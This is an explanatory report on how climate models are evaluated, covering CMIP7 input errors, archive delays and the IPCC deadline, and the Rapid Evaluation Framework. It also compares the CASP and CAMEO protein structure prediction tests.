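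Dunne and colleagues reply that the necessary capabilities and infrastructure do not yet exist at any modelling centre, or at the national or international level. Their objection is about feasibility, and they seem fairly sympathetic to the idea itself. They say they designed CMIP7 with some components that organisations outside research could take over in later phases.

Hewitt and colleagues propose that CMIP move to yearly updates gradually. It would first test yearly extensions of the forcings as a "semi-operational" activity, separate from its research, and then look at projections if that works. They add that regular delivery needs sustained funding, which may be the hardest condition to meet. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* warns that political and funding decisions threaten some of the ocean and satellite measurements it relies on. If countries stop paying for the observations,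 comparing models with observations every year would be much less useful.

### The inputs and the archive in 2026

The first year of CMIP7 data shows that the project is still far from a dependable yearly service. CMIP IPO had told centres to expect the first ozone files by the end of April 2025. Then users found missing values in the volcanic data for the period after the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, and questioned whether the data spread the 1963 eruption of Agung too evenly between the hemispheres. The ozone team's simulations use the volcanic data, so the team had to start again. CMIP IPO estimated a further delay of about two weeks and moved the expected date for the historical ozone files to the end of August. The complete set of inputs was ready two months after that.

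When CMIP IPO announced the volcanic correction in May 2025, it promised centres that it would make no further updates and would only withdraw faulty data, but it could not keep this promise. The table lists input errors that CMIP IPO reported to centres in 2026, and one from PCMDI's catalogue of input data, *input4MIPs source id CMIP7*.

| Reported | Input | Problem | Advice to centres |
|---|---|---|---|
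| 12 February | Historical ozone | A jump between the control data and the historical data | Rerun the affected simulations if possible |
| 12 February | Volcanic aerosol for scenarios | About 10% out of line with pre-industrial values | Use the new version for scenarios |
| 20 March | Nitrogen deposition | An error in the earlier version | Keep existing runs, use the new version for new ones |
| 14 April | Emissions from fires, two scenarios | Every value was zero | Rerun if the model uses these data |
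| Undated | Human-caused emissions, 2022 and 2023 | A bug in placing emissions on the map | Keep existing control and historical runs |

The ozone error mattered most. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet sunlight and heats the upper atmosphere, and many models read its concentration from a file, though some calculate their own. The historical data did not join up with the control data, so a simulation using the file would have included a sudden change in ozone on 1 January 1850 that never happened. The corrected version has about 10% more ozone throughout the historical period.

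On 12 February the chairs of the CMIP Panel recommended that affected centres repeat the control run, the historical run and the atmosphere-only run if they could. Four days later CMIP IPO revised the advice for the control run, the longest in the DECK. That run should use the old files after all, so centres that had already finished it did not need to repeat it.

Some data providers could not produce inputs for all seven scenarios at once, so CMIP prioritized the High and Very Low scenarios. In High, governments roll back climate policy, and in Very Low they cut emissions fast enough to bring warming back close to 1.5°C by 2100. The inputs for both were due by January 2026. Greenhouse gas and emissions data were available by 12 February, land use data followed on 24 February and aerosol data on 26 February. Ozone and nitrogen data were not ready until 14 April, so models that need all of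 these files could not start before then.

The archive was also late. In October 2025, CMIP IPO hoped that centres could publish data before the end of the year. In December, the archive's developers pushed back their dates, partly because there was no CMIP7 data to publish yet, and expected the publishing software to be ready by February. The archive opened on 4 June, after missing two more target dates. Centres still had to register their output grids and describe their models in a standard form before they could upload files. Reviewers check both, but there were few of them. CMIP IPO asked for more volunteers and estimated the work at about 30 minutes a week.

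### What happens when a shared input is wrong

Shared inputs make CMIP a fair comparison, but they also spread mistakes. If every centre uses the same faulty ozone file, the models can still agree with each other, so their agreement doesn't show that the file is correct. Comparing the models with observations can reveal an error, but it won't be obvious whether the error comes from the models or the file. Once the file is corrected, some centres rerun their simulations and others lack the resources to, so part of the difference between their results comes from the ozone data. The CMIP IPO asked any centre that had run both versions to share the results, which would help show how large that part is.

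How long a correction delays a centre depends heavily on how fast the centre can compute. Two hypothetical centres start the historical run on 29 October 2025, when the inputs were complete, and follow the advice to repeat it from 12 February. They then run High and Very Low side by side as soon as they can. One centre simulates 10 years per day and the other 1.06, the actual speed of HadGEM3-GC3.1-LL on NERC's machine in CMIP6.

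| | Fast centre | Slow centre |
|---|---|---|
| Historical run finished, if the ozone had been right | 15 November 2025 | 9 April 2026 |
| Historical run finished, with the restart | 1 March 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Both scenarios finished, if the ozone had been right | 22 April 2026 | 28 June 2026 |
| Both scenarios finished, with the restart | 22 April 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

The slow centre loses 101 days, while the fast centre loses none because it has to wait for the scenario inputs anyway. About 14 centres had told CMIP they intended to deliver these simulations by 1 July, the date by which the regional, impact and ice-sheet groups needed them. Without the ozone error, the slow centre would have met that deadline with three days to spare if the archive had accepted its files quickly enough.

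With yearly updates, a mistake would stay in the standard data for a year or so instead of seven, and a centre that couldn't manage a rerun could wait for the next release. But centres would have less time to correct mistakes before the next release. CMIP IPO reported the ozone error 106 days after announcing the complete inputs, which is 29% of a yearly cycle. The slow centre would need another 162 days to repeat its historical run, finishing on day 268. If the error had been reported after day 203, the next year's data would have arrived before the rerun was done.

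A yearly cycle would also leave less time to check each release. People outside the data teams found many of these errors by trying the files, and reported them publicly. CMIP already releases preliminary versions of some inputs for testing, and a yearly cycle would probably have to reserve a few months for that. The bug in the 2022 and 2023 emissions did not affect the standard historical runs because they stop at 2021. Similarly, if yearly releases keep the older years fixed and add the new ones separately, a mistake in the latest data should not force anyone to repeat the whole simulation.

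### CMIP7 data and the IPCC's moving deadline

In May 2026, Dingley and colleagues expected the first CMIP7 datasets by the summer and recommended that centres publish more widely by the end of the year. On 1 September, Hausfather (2026) wrote in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that modelling groups were "just getting started" on the full simulations. In mid-November, speakers at *All things CMIP7* (2026), a seminar organised by the European modelling project EERIE, presented results from data that were in the archive "or on the way", including output from a high-resolution Met Office model. Neither of these later sources gives a number of models, but a complete set from all of the 30 or more expected centres was probably still some way off.

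CLIVAR, an international research programme on the oceans and climate, gives 15 March 2027 as the deadline for the IPCC's seventh assessment. It is organising a three-day workshop in January, in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo, where researchers will analyse whichever CMIP7 simulations are available. They will then have 66 days to turn their results into papers. The deadline is 284 days after the opening of the archive.

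The rest of the IPCC's timetable is uncertain. The assessment consists of three reports, covering climate science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Governments disagree about whether all three should be ready for the global stocktake in 2028. Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026) reports that in October, for the sixth meeting in a row, they failed to agree on a timeline. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the loudest supporters of publishing the impacts and emissions reports after the stocktake. Several other countries warned that this would undermine climate action.

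The climate science report, which draws most directly on CMIP, is less affected than this might suggest. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained after the October meeting, all of which put that report in April or May 2028. The dates for the impacts report range from July 2028 to April 2029, so a later schedule could give groups such as ISIMIP up to nine more months. Even the latest date for the science report would be only 23 months after CMIP7's archive opened, compared with 39 months in CMIP6.

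Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a budget for 2027, but put off the timeline until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026, which they will now fail to do. The Singapore meeting is also in the same month as the 15 March deadline for the science that goes into the reports. Modelling centres still have to plan for that deadline, since they can't count on a later one.

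### Can AI emulators shorten the simulation step?

An emulator is a program that learns to reproduce the results of a slower model. Simple emulators already provide early estimates. Dingley and colleagues used one, FaIR, to estimate global temperatures under all seven scenarios before the archive opened. AI emulators can produce much more detail, including maps of daily weather. Climate scientists have started to use them to tune models, produce larger sets of runs, and fill in scenarios that nobody has simulated in full.

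That last use could save CMIP some time. High and Very Low are close to opposite ends of the range, so a centre might simulate those two and estimate some of the other five with an emulator. Using an emulator for conditions outside its training data would be riskier. Gavin Schmidt's *AI and climate modeling update* (2026) describes AIMIP, a comparison project that tests atmospheric emulators trained on a reconstruction of past weather. They work well for short forecasts. When the testers raised ocean temperatures everywhere by the same amount, the emulators' results differed widely and were mostly unreliable. One likely reason is that today's weather is usually a good guide to tomorrow's, and an emulator that has learned this will tend to stay close to the old climate when it should warm up.

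Schmidt concludes that none of these emulators is a real climate model yet, because they don't respond to carbon dioxide. This rules them out for most of the DECK experiments, which measure that response.

AI agents might help more indirectly, by translating climate models so that they run faster. Most climate models are written in Fortran for ordinary processors, and some groups have spent years and millions of dollars translating theirs to run on graphics chips. Schmidt points to an August 2026 preprint by Koldunov and colleagues, who used agents to translate a complete ocean model quickly without compromising the physics. Faster models would help centres like the slow one in the example above, but they would have helped the fast one very little, because it spent 44 days waiting for scenario inputs and then only 8 days running the scenarios.

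## The Rapid Evaluation Framework: automatic checks of each new climate simulation

Researchers still have to compare a faster climate model's output with observations. Until now this could take months and require downloading terabytes of data, according to CMIP's *Scientists launch open-access framework to rapidly evaluate next-generation climate models* (2026). Each centre evaluated its own model in its own way and published the results in separate papers, often too late for the IPCC. The Rapid Evaluation Framework (REF) is open-source software that automatically runs a standard set of comparisons once a centre has published its data. Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track*.

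### How a model version gets its name

The REF selects files automatically by their labels, so the labels have to be right. A historical run of UKESM1-3-LL, a British model that had data in the CMIP7 archive by October 2026, is one example. Before a centre can publish such a run, it has to register its institution, the grids on which it will publish data, and the model with all its components. Each grid receives a label, unless another centre has already registered the same grid. The model receives a source_id, the name under which the archive files all the model's output. A new version of the model gets a new source_id.

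A centre usually runs the same experiment several times, so each run also has a label such as r1i1p1f1. The four numbers identify the run's starting point, the method of initialising it, the version of the model's physics and the version of the forcings. Two researchers can use this label, with the names of the institution and the experiment, to confirm that they are discussing the same simulation.

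In June 2026 the CMIP IPO advised centres to begin registration about a month before preparing their data. Centres can format their files under a provisional source_id while volunteers review the model's description.

### From the archive to the dashboard

When the centre uploads its files, the publishing software automatically checks that each one follows CMIP's data standards. These checks can't show whether the simulated climate is realistic. The REF has further requirements, so its public dashboard may omit a simulation that anyone can download from the archive.

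The REF receives notice of new data from the archive, or checks for it periodically. It records each dataset's model, experiment, variable and period in a database, then compares these records with the inputs each diagnostic needs. A diagnostic is one comparison, such as a model's sea surface temperatures against measured ones. The table gives four examples.

| Diagnostic | Runs it needs | Observations |
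|---|---|---|
| Sea surface temperature | Historical | World Ocean Atlas 2023 |
| Strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation | Historical | RAPID instruments at 26.5°N |
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity (eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles) | Control, quadrupled carbon dioxide | None |
| Zero emissions commitment (further warming after emissions stop) | Constant emissions, then zero emissions | None |

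If a centre has published only its historical run, the REF can calculate the two ocean diagnostics. It adds climate sensitivity automatically once the control run and the quadrupled carbon dioxide run are in the archive.

Next, the REF arranges the tasks in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows lead from each task to those that need its output and never form a loop. To estimate climate sensitivity, for example, the software can average both runs over the globe at the same time, but it must finish both averages before subtracting one from the other.

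The REF manages this process but leaves the scientific calculations to existing packages, according to *Concepts*, a guide from Climate-REF, the project that develops the software. It collects their results in a common format and publishes them on the dashboard, which CMIP (2026) says is updated daily. Visitors can look up a model's values, compare them with those of other models, download the figures and see which datasets went into each result. The REF also keeps a digital fingerprint of the inputs. If a centre replaces a faulty dataset, the fingerprint changes and the REF repeats the calculation.

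Climate-REF's *Solve Diagnostics* says it is normal for some calculations to fail. The REF automatically retries those that failed because a computer crashed or ran out of memory, but someone has to fix any bug in the diagnostic itself. In an example in Climate-REF's *Using pre-computed results*, 12 of 19 runs of one diagnostic had succeeded. A gap on the dashboard may therefore reflect missing data or broken software, and is not evidence against the climate model.

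The calculations are quick. Climate-REF's *HPCExecutor* reports timings for 58 diagnostics on one node of Perlmutter, a US supercomputer. They took 28.6 minutes with 16 workers (processes that each run one diagnostic at a time), 18.1 minutes with 32 and 16.3 minutes with 64. The last doubling saved less than two minutes because the whole set can't finish before its slowest diagnostic. Based on the 16-worker run, a single worker would need at most 7.6 hours. Climate-REF doesn't give the amount of model data in this test, and a full archive could take much longer. Still, simulating the years 1850 to 2021 takes more than 17 days at 10 simulated years per day, so the diagnostics add very little time.

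### Diagnostics, metrics and scores

Each diagnostic contains one or more metrics, which are single statistical calculations such as the average error. A score is a number between 0 and 1, calculated by converting a metric or combining several metrics or scores.

Two of the simplest metrics are bias and root mean squared error:

*bias = average of (model − observation)*

*root mean squared error = √(average of (model − observation)²)*

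Climate-REF's *Five-minute Quick Start* uses both to compare a model's sea surface temperatures with a set of observations called HadISST. In the invented example below, the ocean has four regions of equal area, and the figures are long-term average temperatures in °C.

| Region | Observed | Model A | Error of A | Model B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 27.0 | 28.0 | +1.0 | 27.5 | +0.5 |
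| Subtropical | 22.0 | 21.0 | −1.0 | 22.5 | +0.5 |
| Temperate | 12.0 | 13.0 | +1.0 | 12.5 | +0.5 |
| Polar | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

Model A has a bias of zero because its positive and negative errors cancel. Model B has a bias of 0.5°C. Errors of opposite sign don't cancel in the root mean squared error, which is 1.0°C for A and 0.5°C for B.

These errors can be converted into scores with a formula that is also illustrative, *e*^(−*x*), where *x* is the size of the error in degrees, so that a perfect result scores 1. Model A scores 1.00 for bias and 0.37 for root mean squared error, an average of 0.68. Model B scores 0.61 on both. Model A has the higher average, although Model B is closer to the observations in every region.

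This is one reason not to use the scores to rank models. Hoffman and colleagues write that the scores are not meant to separate good models from bad ones, and they want users to look at the maps and graphs behind them. Their example is plant growth in ACCESS-ESM1-5, a CMIP6 model. Globally, the model's plants take up the most carbon at about the right time of year, although the seasonal swing is too small. The map shows that the timing of the peak is wrong by four months or more in many places, and that uptake in the tropics is mostly too high.

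Models also have different strengths. One that simulates rainfall well but ocean temperatures badly may suit a study of floods but not one of fisheries. The REF therefore provides the results separately and leaves the choice of model to the user.

### Private runs during development

A modelling centre can also install the REF on its own computers and use it on unpublished simulations. Climate-REF's *Using the REF in a Modelling Centre* recommends starting with one model, one experiment and one run. The files must follow CMIP's format, which may mean reformatting the output of every test run. But the REF does not check every label against CMIP's official lists, so a centre can invent a source_id for each experimental version of its model.

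This lets developers see what a change to the model has done. If they rewrite the code for clouds, they can run the old and new versions through the same diagnostics to check whether the simulated rainfall has improved and whether anything else has got worse. They can also catch mistakes before publication, so other people don't download faulty data.

Small differences between versions are hard to interpret because, as in CovidMIP, they may be due to random weather. El Niño events in a historical run also aren't expected to fall in the same years as the real ones, so Hoffman and colleagues recommend comparing long-term statistics rather than individual years. Their priorities for later versions of the REF include showing how much of a result could be due to chance. Until then, a centre would have to run each version several times to find out.

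Hoffman and colleagues think that adjusting a model just to score well would be of little practical use. There are many diagnostics, the observational datasets are not fully consistent with each other, and a model that has to obey physics can't match all of them. This argument is convincing for the full set of diagnostics, but less so for any one of them. If developers adjust the clouds until the reflected sunlight matches satellite measurements, the match is no longer independent evidence that the clouds are right.

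### What 17 months of development produced

The CMIP Panel approved the REF's design in July 2024, and development began in October. A test version followed in May 2025. CMIP launched the first full version, with CMIP6 data, on 7 October 2025. It launched the version for CMIP7 on 9 March 2026, about 17 months after development began.

As with CovidMIP, much of the speed came from reuse. The developers took their diagnostics from four existing packages: ESMValTool, PMP, ILAMB and IOMB. Researchers had already used ESMValTool for several chapters of the last IPCC report. Getting the packages to work together still took considerable effort, because they weren't designed to, and the developers had to change them as little as possible to avoid disrupting other users.

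Reusing existing packages also limited what the REF could test. None of the packages had code to measure the heat stored in the ocean, large waves in the atmosphere, or the spread between runs of the same model, so the team dropped these three planned diagnostics. Ocean heat is a notable omission because the ocean absorbs most of the extra heat from global warming.

Centres are asked to supply 80 variables for the REF, about 4% of the 1,991 in the CMIP7 data request. The first version uses only monthly averages. These can show that a summer was too warm, but they largely hide a three-day heatwave or a tropical cyclone. People who plan for floods and heat need to know how well a model simulates these events, so for now they have to test that separately.

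Most diagnostics also treat the observations as exact. In the invented example, model B was 0.5°C too warm, but if the thermometers had read 0.3°C too low, its real bias would be only 0.2°C. Hoffman and colleagues say diagnostics ignore such errors mainly because observational datasets lack complete and accurate uncertainty estimates. They have written guidance for data providers on how to supply these estimates, and they plan to compare models with more than one set of observations.

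### The first CMIP7 data

The version that CMIP launched in March 2026 was not ready for CMIP7 in every respect. With no real CMIP7 data available, the developers had tested the software on converted CMIP6 data. Climate-REF's *Changelog*, a record of each new release, shows how much they still had to fix:

| Release (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Two diagnostics of the response to carbon dioxide now work with CMIP7 data |
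| 15 July | Cloud and most ozone diagnostics now work with CMIP7 data |
| 4 September | The REF now searches deeply nested folders, where it had previously missed CMIP7 files |
| 23 October | The REF can download published CMIP7 data, and an El Niño diagnostic and a sea ice diagnostic can use them |

The October release came 141 days after the archive opened. The El Niño and sea ice diagnostics had failed because they expected a model's atmosphere and ocean data to have the same grid label, but in CMIP7 each has its own. The same assumption had excluded some CMIP6 models, including those from IPSL.

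In September, CMIP was promising CMIP7 results "in due course", and Climate-REF's release notes up to 12 November did not announce any on the public dashboard. CMIP says that nobody should use the results to draw conclusions about CMIP7 models as a group until at least three centres have published at least three models. The dashboard will describe the results as preliminary until more than 20 centres have published more than 20 models, which is about two-thirds of the just over 30 centres expected. The REF can compare one new simulation with observations within days, but a comparison of the whole generation still depends on how quickly the other centres publish theirs.

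Automation can also produce mistakes quickly. In October the developers fixed an error that had swapped the model and the observations in some cloud and sea ice results. Because of another error, the REF had reported observed regional climate trends as the model's own. Like the faulty ozone file, such an error can affect many models, but correcting it takes much less time because the REF can repeat a calculation in minutes or hours.

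These corrections require ongoing work. Climate-REF published 19 versions between 8 July and 12 November 2026, about one a week. The European Space Agency and the US Department of Energy paid for the initial development, but Hoffman and colleagues expect future contributors to find their own funding.

### What becomes faster

The REF shortens the time between publishing a simulation and seeing how it compares with observations. Suppose the comparison takes three months by hand, and a centre publishes its data on 1 December 2026, 104 days before the deadline for the next IPCC assessment. An analyst would have about two weeks left to write a paper. If the results were on the dashboard the next day, the analyst would have more than three months.

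Over a whole phase, the saving is much smaller. Three months is about 8% of the 39 months between CMIP6's first data and the IPCC report. The REF has no effect on how long it takes to agree on experiments, prepare forcing data or run the simulations.

The framework also can't replace the research that follows. The dashboard may show that a model's Atlantic circulation is too weak, but researchers still have to work out why and whether it matters for the projections. Any paper they write then has to pass review. Hoffman and colleagues submitted their own paper in June 2025, and the journal published it 434 days later, five months after the launch of the CMIP7 version.

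The REF may still save the IPCC's authors a good deal of work. CMIP Panel co-chair Helene Hewitt says the scientists who assisted them in the last assessment put a lot of effort into producing metrics and plots. The REF can supply some of these. It also helps researchers who lack the computers or internet connection to process terabytes of data.

### Why the same observations can test several generations of models

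Researchers can test each new generation of climate models against the same measurements, because a past observation, such as the surface temperature of the Pacific in 1995, does not depend on the model being tested. They have already used ILAMB and IOMB on both CMIP5 and CMIP6. The measurements are public, but a climate model has to calculate the temperature from its equations and the forcings, and a change that improves the results for one region may make them worse for another.

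A test can also stay useful when its details change, because CMIP keeps the models' output. In October 2026 the REF's El Niño diagnostics switched to newer versions of two observational datasets, and one ozone diagnostic began to cover 1990 to 2000 instead of 2005 to 2014. Results from before and after such a change are not comparable, but the REF can recalculate the old models' results from their archived output, which an AI evaluator can't do for a withdrawn model.

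Comparing generations of models still requires care. The REF's cloud diagnostic uses the years 2002 to 2014 for CMIP6 and 2002 to 2021 for CMIP7, so some of the difference between two results may come from the extra years. Measuring how much the models have improved would require using the same years for both. Even then, a good match with the past doesn't guarantee a good projection. The REF can compare the models' climate sensitivities with each other, but there is no direct measurement of how much the Earth will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles.

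Tests based on observations can also reach a kind of saturation. Suppose two models differ from the observations by 0.1°C and 0.2°C, but the observations themselves may be wrong by 0.3°C. The model with the larger difference could then be the more accurate one, so the test can no longer establish which is better. Most of the REF's diagnostics don't account for observational uncertainty, so their results would not show that this point had been reached. More accurate observations could make the same diagnostic useful again.

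## CASP and CAMEO: a two-yearly contest and a weekly test of protein structure prediction

Researchers can use the REF to test a new climate model against decades-old measurements. But most programs that predict the shapes of proteins have learned from the shapes that biologists have already published, so testing them fairly requires new ones. The field has two such tests: a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994, and a weekly automated test called CAMEO, which started in 2012.

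A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its shape affects what it does. Biologists usually know the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, long before they know the shape. To measure the shape, they fire X-rays at protein crystals, image frozen samples with an electron microscope, or use magnetic resonance. Measuring a single structure can take years, according to Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. The prediction task is to calculate the atoms' positions from the sequence. Many proteins work in groups, so a task may include several chains. It may also include DNA, RNA, or a ligand, which is a small molecule, such as a drug, that attaches to the protein.

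### CASP: confidential structures and human assessors

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) depends on experimenters who have measured a structure, or soon will, but haven't published it. They give the organisers the sequence and keep the structure confidential until the predictions are in. Before CASP, researchers typically tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* warns that this can bias predictions towards the known answer, even when researchers are careful.

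The latest round, CASP17, began releasing targets (the structures to predict) in the week of 27 April 2026 and was due to release the last by 31 July. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic prediction servers usually get 72 hours for a target, and groups that include human experts get two weeks. The season closed on 11 September. CASP scheduled the results for 29 November, the day before its conference in Rome.

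Independent scientists assess the predictions, and they can't compete in the category they assess. They start from the criteria of earlier rounds and may add their own. Where possible, they also apply the previous round's criteria, so readers can see how much a change in scoring affected the results. The organisers then invite the groups with the most accurate predictions or the most interesting methods to give talks.

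### One week in CAMEO

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn) tests predictions against structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures. The PDB releases new structures every Wednesday but publishes their sequences four days earlier, so anyone can predict a structure from its sequence before the measured structure is public.

The table shows an average week, with times from CAMEO's *General Workflow*. The numbers are averages over the 76 weeks to mid-June 2025, calculated from totals in *Beyond Single Chains* by CAMEO's developers, Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025).

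| Time (UTC) | Step | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 03:00 | The PDB publishes the sequences of the coming entries | 311 entries |
| Saturday | CAMEO filters the entries and sends targets to the servers | 161 targets: 43 hard, 28 medium, 90 ligand |
| Saturday to Tuesday | Servers predict the structures | Up to 93 hours |
| Wednesday, 00:00 | Predictions close and the PDB releases the structures | – |
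| From Wednesday | CAMEO scores the predictions automatically | – |

CAMEO's software rates difficulty by comparing each sequence with those already in the PDB. Roughly, a protein is easy if a known one matches at least 85% of its sequence, medium if it has only a more distant relative, and hard if it has none. CAMEO skips easy targets unless they contain a ligand that the similar structures lack, and these exceptions are the 90 ligand targets.

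CAMEO's scoring also has to work without people. A common way to score a prediction is to lay it over the real structure and measure how far apart the atoms are. But some proteins have two rigid parts joined by a flexible hinge. If a program predicts both parts correctly but gets the angle between them wrong, one part will seem badly predicted, so somebody has to split the protein up before scoring it. *Data to knowledge*, a 2015 review, says that newer scores that avoid this problem made CAMEO possible.

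One of them, LDDT, uses only the distances between nearby atoms. It calculates the share of these distances that the program predicted to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages the four shares. If a structure has four such distances and the predictions are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 ångströms, the shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%, so the score is 0.56.

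### How the two tests compare

| | CASP | CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Targets per year | About 50 | About 8,400 |
| Time from the close of predictions to results | 79 days in 2026 | Days |
| Choice of targets | Organisers look for structures that current methods get wrong | Software checks similarity to known sequences |
| Judgement | Independent assessors | Automatic scores, with no overall ranking |
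| Who can take part | Servers and expert groups | Servers only |

The figure for CASP is half of the 101 targets that its organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), count for the 2024 round in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. (CASP's website gives more than 150 for the same round, presumably on a different definition.)

A group that entered CASP17 in its first week had to wait 216 days for the results. A group that finished its method just after the season closed will wait more than two years, if the next round follows the same calendar. With CAMEO, the longest wait is about 11 days plus scoring, with up to seven days until the next Saturday and four for the predictions.

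CASP's 216-day wait is tolerable because the best methods last for years. AlphaFold 2, the AI system that Google DeepMind entered in 2020, is still in use, and in 2026 CASP pointed biologists to a tool based on it. For a method that lasts six years, the ratio of wait to lifespan is 0.1. For a model that lasts 56 days, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did on Google's API, the ratio would be 3.9 with CASP's wait and 0.2 with CAMEO's.

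The wait matters more to people who are still developing a method. *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO) complementing the critical assessment of structure prediction* argues that they benefit from more frequent tests on larger sets of data. They can also enter CAMEO under a disguised name, so a bad week doesn't hurt their reputation. *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* describes an early deep-learning method that joined CAMEO in September 2016, just after that year's CASP season. Its developers had blind results on 41 hard targets by the end of October, while the next CASP wasn't until 2018.

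CASP can admit more kinds of method than CAMEO. CASP's interim count for the 2026 round lists 195 registered expert groups and 74 registered servers. CAMEO had only about 30 servers in 2016, partly because many CASP servers were not fully automatic and couldn't handle as many targets as CAMEO required. Recruiting has since become harder because, according to Robin and colleagues, many developers now publish software for others to run, and many can't afford the computers to offer a public server.

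Servers choose which types of target to receive and don't always return a prediction, which weakens CAMEO's main advantage, its number of targets. When Robin and colleagues compared methods for predicting protein complexes, they had 3,402 suitable targets but only four methods: three participants and AlphaFold 3, which CAMEO runs itself. Only 516 of the targets had predictions from all four methods. That is still about 13 times the 40 complexes in the 2024 round of CASP.

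### What each test found about AlphaFold

CASP scores predictions of single proteins from 0 to 100, where a score in the 20s means the prediction looks nothing like the real structure. Chen reports that scores were mostly in the 30s to 50s before 2020, when AlphaFold 2 reached the 90s even on the hardest proteins. This jump showed up in CASP because DeepMind entered. A weekly test would not reveal a breakthrough any sooner if nobody connected the new method to it.

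Predictions of protein complexes made a similar leap at CASP in 2022, after other groups had built on AlphaFold. In 2024, predictions of single proteins improved little, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions are now about as close to the measurements as experimental error allows. Predictions of complexes improved slightly, although the assessors suspected that some of the gain came from easier targets. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

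For much of CASP's history, methods with human input performed better than automatic servers, but in 2024 an automatic server did best on single proteins. Excluding experts is therefore less of a limitation for CAMEO than it used to be, at least for single proteins.

CAMEO's large number of targets was most useful for ligands. Its targets included 4,141 drug-like ligands, enough to compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones, and AlphaFold 3 did worse the less a target resembled the structures available for its training. Overall, it placed about 40% of drug-like ligands correctly, meaning within 2 ångströms. This beat the older methods CAMEO ran for comparison but was well below AlphaFold 3's published result on PoseBusters, a fixed public test set. CASP also found that ligand predictions often fell short of experimental accuracy, but its 228 complexes from drug companies involved only four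 proteins, all well-known drug targets.

Automatic scores can mislead, though. In CAMEO, AlphaFold 3 did relatively well on targets with antibodies, with a median LDDT of 0.81, but CASP calls complexes of this kind "a major failure area for current deep learning methods". The LDDT score is probably high because most of the distances it measures are within a single chain, so a prediction can score well even if it attaches the antibody in the wrong place. CAMEO's separate scores for the places where chains meet were generally lower.

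AlphaFold 3 also scored lower than two other methods on complexes made of identical chains. This was largely because the PDB's advance notice doesn't include the number of copies, and CAMEO runs AlphaFold 3 as if there were always one copy. Robin and colleagues explain this in their paper but note that CAMEO doesn't routinely run several of the paper's detailed analyses. A user who saw only the main weekly scores could easily misread them.

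### Both projects in 2025 and 2026

CAMEO still runs weekly, but its format has changed. In 2021 it sent out 20 protein targets a week, as *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)* describes. It now sends whole complexes, including DNA, RNA and ligands, and has discontinued the single-chain category along with three others. Its developers are considering running other people's software themselves, so that a method would no longer need its own server.

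CASP has also moved to harder problems, such as antibodies, RNA, and proteins that switch between several shapes. In its call for targets, CASP told experimenters that a structure AlphaFold 3 can already predict well is probably too easy. It added that this narrower focus makes good targets harder to find. *Engaging the Community* (Elofsson, Kretsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the online special interest groups that CASP set up in 2023 to make better use of the year and a half between seasons.

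In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an early report on the 2026 results for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Their source is the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team. The team's software runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from the results. A first place doesn't show how accurate predictions of immune complexes have become, because all the entries may have been inaccurate.

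DeepMind has dissolved its AlphaFold team, as reported in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. CASP co-founder John Moult doubts this will do much harm, because other groups are continuing the work.

It is unclear whether NIH still funds CASP. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a US government grant record, lists $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and an end date of 31 May 2025. CASP17 went ahead anyway, and its website names the same NIH institute as a sponsor, though that line may be out of date. CAMEO is part of the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics' portfolio of databases and software.

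### A steady supply of unseen answers

CASP and CAMEO don't have to measure protein structures themselves, because laboratories do that for their own research and would continue if both projects closed. A weekly test is possible because the PDB releases about 311 new structures a week, on a fixed day, and publishes each sequence before its structure. If it released them together, CAMEO would have no time to collect predictions.

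CASP needs more effort than CAMEO to obtain its targets. It asks experimenters to offer structures and to hold back any paper, preprint or talk about them until the predictions are in. In return, it invites them to co-author papers. CASP obtained 1,300 targets over its first 16 rounds, and CAMEO would use as many in about eight weeks. But CAMEO has no such agreement with experimenters, so a preprint could occasionally reveal a structure before the predictions are in.

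CAMEO also doesn't need to keep old targets secret, because new ones arrive every Saturday. Robin and colleagues warn that developers are quickly adding fixed test sets such as PoseBusters to their training data, but this practice does CAMEO little harm.

### Does AI evaluation have such a supply?

Forecasting comes closest. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament in the summer of 2026 in which AI bots predicted the answers to new questions. Developers could enter a bot at any time and improve it during the tournament. No model can have already learned the outcome of next month's events, and those events happen whether or not anyone is testing AI. However, forecasting is only one skill, and a question about the next six months can take six months to score.

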